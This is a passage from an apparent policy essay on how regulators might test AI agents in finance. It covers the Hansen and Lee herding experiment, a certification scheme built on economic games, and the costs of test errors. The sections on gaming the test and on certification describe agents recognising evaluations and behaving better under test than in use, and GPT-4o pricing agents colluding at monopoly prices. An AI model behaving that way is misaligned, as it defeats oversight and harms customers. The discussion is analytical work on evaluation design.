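A month later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects from companies that launch agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls work under stress. The regulator also plans to assess agent services continuously as they change. Albu's account does not mention a compulsory test of an agent's preferences or biases.

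Other ideas are still only recommendations. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) proposed both expanding the regulator's AI Lab so that it could evaluate models and stress-testing how different firms' systems behave together. Mills also pointed out that the FCA authorises particular activities, and a general-purpose chatbot may influence people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out any of them. About 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and a test that applied only to authorised firms might never reach those tools.

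The CMA and FCA also work with the UK's data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (October 2026) covers how existing law applies to personal agents. Voluntary testing reaches only the firms that come forward, and in a letter to ministers in November 2026, the four regulators complained that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

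The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a duty to assess tendencies. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to evaluate "propensities" as well as capabilities. But the aim is to assess large-scale dangers such as loss of control, and the code does not require bias questions or economic games.

### A herding experiment with people and models

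*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a working paper, is a good example of what a regulator might learn from a behavioural test if it adopted one. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, studied herding, in which investors disregard their own information and follow the market. Herding can inflate a bubble, so a supervisor would want to know whether AI traders are prone to it.

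The experiment copies one that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London and published in 2009. Eight traders take turns to buy one unit of an asset, sell one or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. White suggests 100 and blue suggests 0. Before the computer picks who trades next, all the traders state what they would do with each signal, so the experimenters can see whether the signal changes their decisions.

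A computerised market maker starts the price at 50 and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the first version of the game, every trader has a signal and the market maker's calculation accounts for this, so one purchase raises the price to 70. A trader who then gets a white signal values the asset at 84 and should buy, and one who gets a blue signal values it at 50 and should sell. Following one's own signal is the most profitable choice after any series of trades, because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed.

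In the second version, the market maker assigns only a 15% chance to anything having happened to the asset, so it treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. The traders know that something has happened because they receive signals only when it has. The table applies the game's formulas to a market with more purchases than sales.

| Purchases minus sales | Price | Value to a trader with a white signal | Value to a trader with a blue signal |
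|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 54 | 84 | 49 |
| 2 | 58 | 92 | 69 |
| 3 | 62 | 96 | 83 |

Once purchases outnumber sales by two, the asset is worth more than its price even to a trader with a blue signal. That trader should ignore the signal and buy, so herding is now the profitable choice.

Hansen and Lee gave the same game to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders. The prompt included the price, the trading history and the agent's own earlier decisions and reasons. The table compares the models' average with the professionals' results.

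| Decision | People, version 1 | Models, version 1 | People, version 2 | Models, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on both signals | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Do nothing on both signals | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Sell on white, buy on blue | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

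Hansen and Lee call the first row "rational" and conclude that the models were more rational than the professionals. The label fits the first version of the game but not the second, where the models never herded even though herding would have been the most profitable choice in 36.6% of their decisions. Each of those decisions included a choice that lowered the models' expected earnings, yet nearly all of their decisions count as "rational".

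The models' stated reasons show that three of the four usually calculated the asset's value from the signal alone. For example, when purchases outnumbered sales by three and the price was 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a blue signal made the asset worth 30, and decided to sell. That value would have been correct if nobody had traded yet, but given the trading history, the asset was worth 83.

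The same mistake explains the third row of the table. All of the models' identical trades in the first version went against the market. An agent that values the asset at 30 on a blue signal and 70 on a white one will buy on either signal when the price falls to 16, even though the low price reflects other traders' bad news.

The models varied widely around the average. In the first version, Llama 3 followed both signals in 97.7% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed both in only 37% and 38%, less often than people. People did not herd much either. In a presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) split the professionals' identical trades by direction and found that herding made up about 5% of the professionals' decisions in the first version and 6% in the second.

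### How instructions changed the result

Hansen and Lee reasoned that a bank would adjust a trading model to earn as much as possible, so they ran the game again and told the agents in the prompt when herding was optimal. The agents then herded in 47.4% of decisions. Their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency but became much more variable. They still missed many chances, since herding was the best choice in 81.5% of these decisions. They also traded against the market 6.6% of the time, which is never profitable in this game.

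The prompt gave the agents the answer, though the abstract describes this as guiding them to maximise profit. Asking for profit alone had little effect. In the first version of the game, an agent told to be perfectly rational and maximise its payoff followed both signals in 59% of decisions, about the same as with no such instruction. An agent told that greed and fear partly drove its decisions followed both in 90%. Hansen and Lee describe the results as strikingly similar across personalities, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 59% and 90%, though none of the personalities herded.

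When the signals were coloured green for good news and red for bad, the agents behaved much as before. With the colours reversed, they made complete errors in a quarter of all decisions, selling on good news and buying on bad. That average came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was barely affected. Hansen and Lee expect that people would struggle with the reversed colours too, but nobody has tested this.

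### What a supervisor could infer

A supervisor could reasonably conclude that these four models, given these prompts, gave too little weight to other people's trades. The June 2026 presentation still used the same four models, which are now old, so even this conclusion may not apply to current agents.

The agents avoided herding by ignoring useful information, a flaw that a firm has good reason to correct. Once the prompt corrected it, the agents no longer avoided herding. The original result therefore does not show that AI traders make markets safer. A supervisor who had tested only the unadjusted model would have learned little about the product that customers or traders eventually used.

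The experiment also leaves out the danger that worries Mills, which is that firms using the same model may all act alike. Hansen and Lee say they set this problem aside. In their game, the computer draws a separate signal for each trader, so agents that follow their own signals often make different trades. In a real market, a thousand copies of one model may read the same news report. If they all misread it, they could all sell without copying one another, so an agent that scores zero for herding could still take part in a mass sell-off.

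Hansen and Lee suggest that reliance on private information could make reactions to news more varied. That depends on each agent having different information. Their design guarantees this, but agents in a market may have the same information.

### A proposal for certification

In the essay *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen and colleagues propose a much fuller system of testing. An accredited evaluator would have the agent play economic games, vary the payoffs and roles, and estimate the agent's preferences from its choices. The evaluator would then check whether those estimates predict what the agent does in new tasks. The choice of games would depend on the law. For example, a trust game might test an agent that handles other people's money, and a repeated pricing game might test one that sets prices.

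The certificate would cover only a stated combination of model, system prompt, tools, field of use and powers to act. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse or the agent would have to be tested again. This makes sense because updating a model changed its choices in the shopping experiments, and changing a few lines of the prompt had the same effect in the herding study. The evaluator could test the agent through controlled access to the running system, so the developer would not have to publish its code or training data.

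Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to make firms take part. The lighter one would give a safe harbour to developers that passed the tests and disclosed how they trained the model. If the agent later caused harm, a court would presume the developer had not been negligent unless someone proved otherwise. The stronger one would require insurance for high-impact systems. Insurers would want evidence before setting a price, which would create a market for independent testers.

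The proposal depends on validation, but the evidence for that so far is thin and comes from the retrained versions of GPT-4o. Training one version on Kantian examples raised its score for resisting prompts designed to get round its safety training from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on a discrimination benchmark from 0.72 to 0.97. The training did not make the model less likely to invent facts. These results show that training on a game can change behaviour elsewhere, but a certifier needs to know whether agents that score better in the games also behave better at work. Three versions of one model are too few to establish that.

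The same essay gives a good reason to doubt that one score could serve for every job. In a simulated market, two agents set prices over repeated rounds and saw their profits after each one. Their prompt told them not to undermine profits. The ordinary GPT-4o, which had seemed generous and trusting in the games, cooperated with its rival and drifted to the monopoly price, sometimes above it. The version trained to be selfish also settled at the monopoly price. Only the Kantian version resisted stable collusion. Cooperation that helps a customer in a trust game can cost customers money when the agent's partner is a competing seller.

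### Gaming the test

A firm that knew the games in advance could train its agent to play them well, or add software that recognised them. Chen and colleagues offer two safeguards. First, the evaluator would keep the exact payoffs, wording and setting secret and draw them from a very large number of combinations. Second, agents that played "fairly" whatever the payoffs would stand out, because even an agent that really preferred fairness should stop playing fairly when that meant giving up enough of its own payoff.

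Secret variations defend well against memorised answers but less well against recognition, since a prisoner's dilemma with new numbers still looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Rigid play is a reason to distrust the estimated preferences, but it doesn't show that a developer rigged the model for the test. The ordinary GPT-4o also played rigidly, and nobody suspects OpenAI of rigging it for this purpose.

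Chen and colleagues also want the law to treat test detection like a defeat device, the software that some cars have used to reduce their emissions only during official tests. The comparison works well if a firm adds software to spot the test. It is less clear what to do about a model that has learned to recognise tests from its ordinary training, without anyone intending it, since the developer may not know how to remove that ability.

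A regulator could avoid arguing about intent by comparing how an agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in normal use. Suppose an agent returns a customer's money in 95% of recognisable trust games but in only 70% of equivalent decisions hidden among its normal tasks. That 25-point gap is enough reason to withdraw the agent's certificate, whatever caused it. To find such a gap, the regulator needs realistic hidden tasks or access to the firm's records, and both are harder to arrange than a set of games.

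### A false pass and a false alarm

A bias battery can be wrong in two ways even when firms are honest. For example, a hypothetical agent that recommends savings accounts passes 20 questions on framing and 20 on loss aversion, all short texts with two clearly different options. In use, it is given a page of eight accounts that differ in several ways, one of which would earn the customer £50 a year more than any other. The agent picks the first account on the page 60% of the time and the best one the other 40%.

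If the best account is equally likely to be anywhere on the page, the customer gets it with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.475

So 52.5% of customers lose £50 a year, an average of £26.25 across all customers. With 100,000 customers, the annual loss is about £2.6 million. If the website sells the first place to a bank with a poorer account, the share who lose rises to 60% and the total to £3 million. The battery missed this because it tested for other biases, and because position tends to matter most when options are hard to tell apart. Adding a question about position would catch this agent but not the next one, which might favour accounts with "Plus" in the name.

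Suppose a lending agent fails the paired gambles every time, choosing the sure gain and then the risky loss, as GPT-4 did. The bank has given it a calculator and a fixed limit on risk. A tester makes 2,000 pairs of loan applications, in which one version mentions a "5% risk of default" and the other a "95% chance of repaying". The agent's decision changes in 12 pairs, seven in one direction and five in the other. The framing bias found in the gambles has no visible effect on the loans. Refusing to certify this agent would protect nobody, and would do harm if the bank went back to a less consistent process.

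How often each mistake happens depends on how well the battery predicts behaviour in use and how common harmful agents are. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are harmful in use, and the battery fails 60% of the harmful ones and 30% of the sound ones.

| Result | Harmful in use | Sound in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Fail | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for a bias battery. One in eight certified agents is harmful, compared with one in five before the test, so the battery has helped. But two-thirds of the agents it rejects are sound. If it failed 60% of both harmful and sound agents, one in five certified agents would be harmful, the same share as without testing. The nearest evidence comes from tests of attitudes and is discouraging, because models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a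 more prejudiced way.

A safe harbour makes a false pass more serious. Someone harmed by the savings agent would have to overcome a legal presumption that its developer had been careful, and that presumption would be based on 40 questions unrelated to the harm.

### When many agents share a bias

When people shop for themselves, one person's odd habit has little effect on a market, and different people's habits partly cancel out. Agents built on the same model have the same habits, so sellers and platforms can learn those habits and charge others for the chance to exploit them.

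The position effects measured in the ACES shopping experiment allow a rough estimate of what the top position on a page could be worth to a seller. The agents' position preferences are the published estimates from August 2025, and the other inputs are assumed. If shoppers all using GPT-4.1 made 10,000 purchases from a page of eight identical products, the top-left product would get 37.4% of sales and the others would average 8.9%. Moving to the top left would bring a seller about 2,850 extra sales. At $5 profit per sale, it would be worth paying the platform up to about $14,000 for that position. Sellers who pay for position may try to recover the cost through higher prices.

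If the shoppers are divided equally among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-left product gets only 20.7% of sales, because the models prefer different columns. That position is now worth about $4,700. But all three models favour the top row, which still gets 70% of sales. Mixing models therefore protects a market only from the biases that differ between them.

This calculation leaves out differences between real products, customers' ability to reject a suggestion, and the changes sellers would make to their prices and descriptions in response. But it shows why a regulator can't judge the effect on a market by testing one agent at a time. An agent with a small bias and half the market may do more damage than one with a large bias and few users. Mills similarly argues for supervision across firms, with regulators mapping which firms depend on the same models and watching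 for correlated behaviour.

### What a sounder test would need

Regulators could instead monitor agents and act when customers complain, which may be enough for many errors. This works badly for position effects, because a customer who gets the second-best savings account never sees what the agent would have chosen if the page had been in a different order, and only an experiment can show that.

The savings and lending examples suggest that such an experiment should start from the agent's job and judge the agent by what it owes the customer. For the CMA's comparison service, that is the cheapest deal that meets the customer's criteria. The tester would then run a randomised choice experiment on realistic cases, varying features such as page order, labels and equivalent wordings. The tester should use the finished product, with its own prompt and tools. Textbook questions could still suggest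 features to vary, but failing one would only be a reason to investigate.

The regulator would also have to decide in advance how large an effect is too large, since with enough cases almost any agent will show some effect. This determines the number of cases. For pairs that differ in one feature, the approximate number needed is

n = 7.84 × s / d²

where s is the share of pairs in which the agent's decision changes and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% threshold. If decisions change in 10% of pairs and the regulator cares about a gap of 2 percentage points, it needs 7.84 × 0.10/0.02² = 1,960 pairs. They should be separate cases, not variations on a few scenarios.

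Assuming each decision costs 50 cents, 1,960 pairs would cost about $2,000. Testing 20 features separately would cost about $40,000, and repeating those tests after every monthly update would cost almost half a million dollars a year. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small firm might give up on agents or stop updating them, which could leave customers with a worse model. Varying all the features at once, as the shopping experiments did, would make it possible to test every feature with the same cases and greatly reduce the cost. Regulators could also ask for a short test after minor updates and a full one after a change of model. Writing realistic cases and agreeing on the right answers would probably cost more than running them.

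Before giving a test any legal privilege, a regulator should find out whether it predicts how agents behave in use. AI Live Testing would be a good place to start, because the firms in it are already using their systems with real customers under the regulator's oversight. The first results might show that the test predicts behavior poorly, and it would be better to learn that before courts start to rely on certificates.

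To test effects on markets, testers would need to run many agents together. They could give copies of one model the same news, mix them with other models, and see whether prices move further than they do with human traders. Nobody knows how closely such a simulation would resemble a real market. Hansen and Lee chose to study individual decisions partly because whole markets are hard to simulate.

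### The case for keeping human benchmarks

Human data is still useful. A bank considering replacing its advisers with an agent needs to know how the advisers do on the same cases. If the agent makes a costly mistake in 3% of cases, it matters whether the advisers make one in 1% or 10%. The CMA holds a firm to the same rules whether a person or an agent deals with the customer, so a court might make a similar comparison between the agent and competent staff.

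Human results can also show that a claim is weaker than it sounds. The finding that the models never herded is less impressive given that the professionals herded in only about 5% or 6% of their decisions.

These uses compare how people and agents perform on the same task, without assuming that the same trait explains both results. The agent doesn't have to resemble a person. GPT-4o's unusual generosity in the trust game is not a defect just because people are less generous, and an agent does not pass just because it neglects other traders' information only as often as a London professional does. The human result shows what customers would get without the agent, but how much error to allow is a separate decision. The limit may need to be stricter for an agent with millions of users than for any one adviser, because the agent's errors are all in the same direction.
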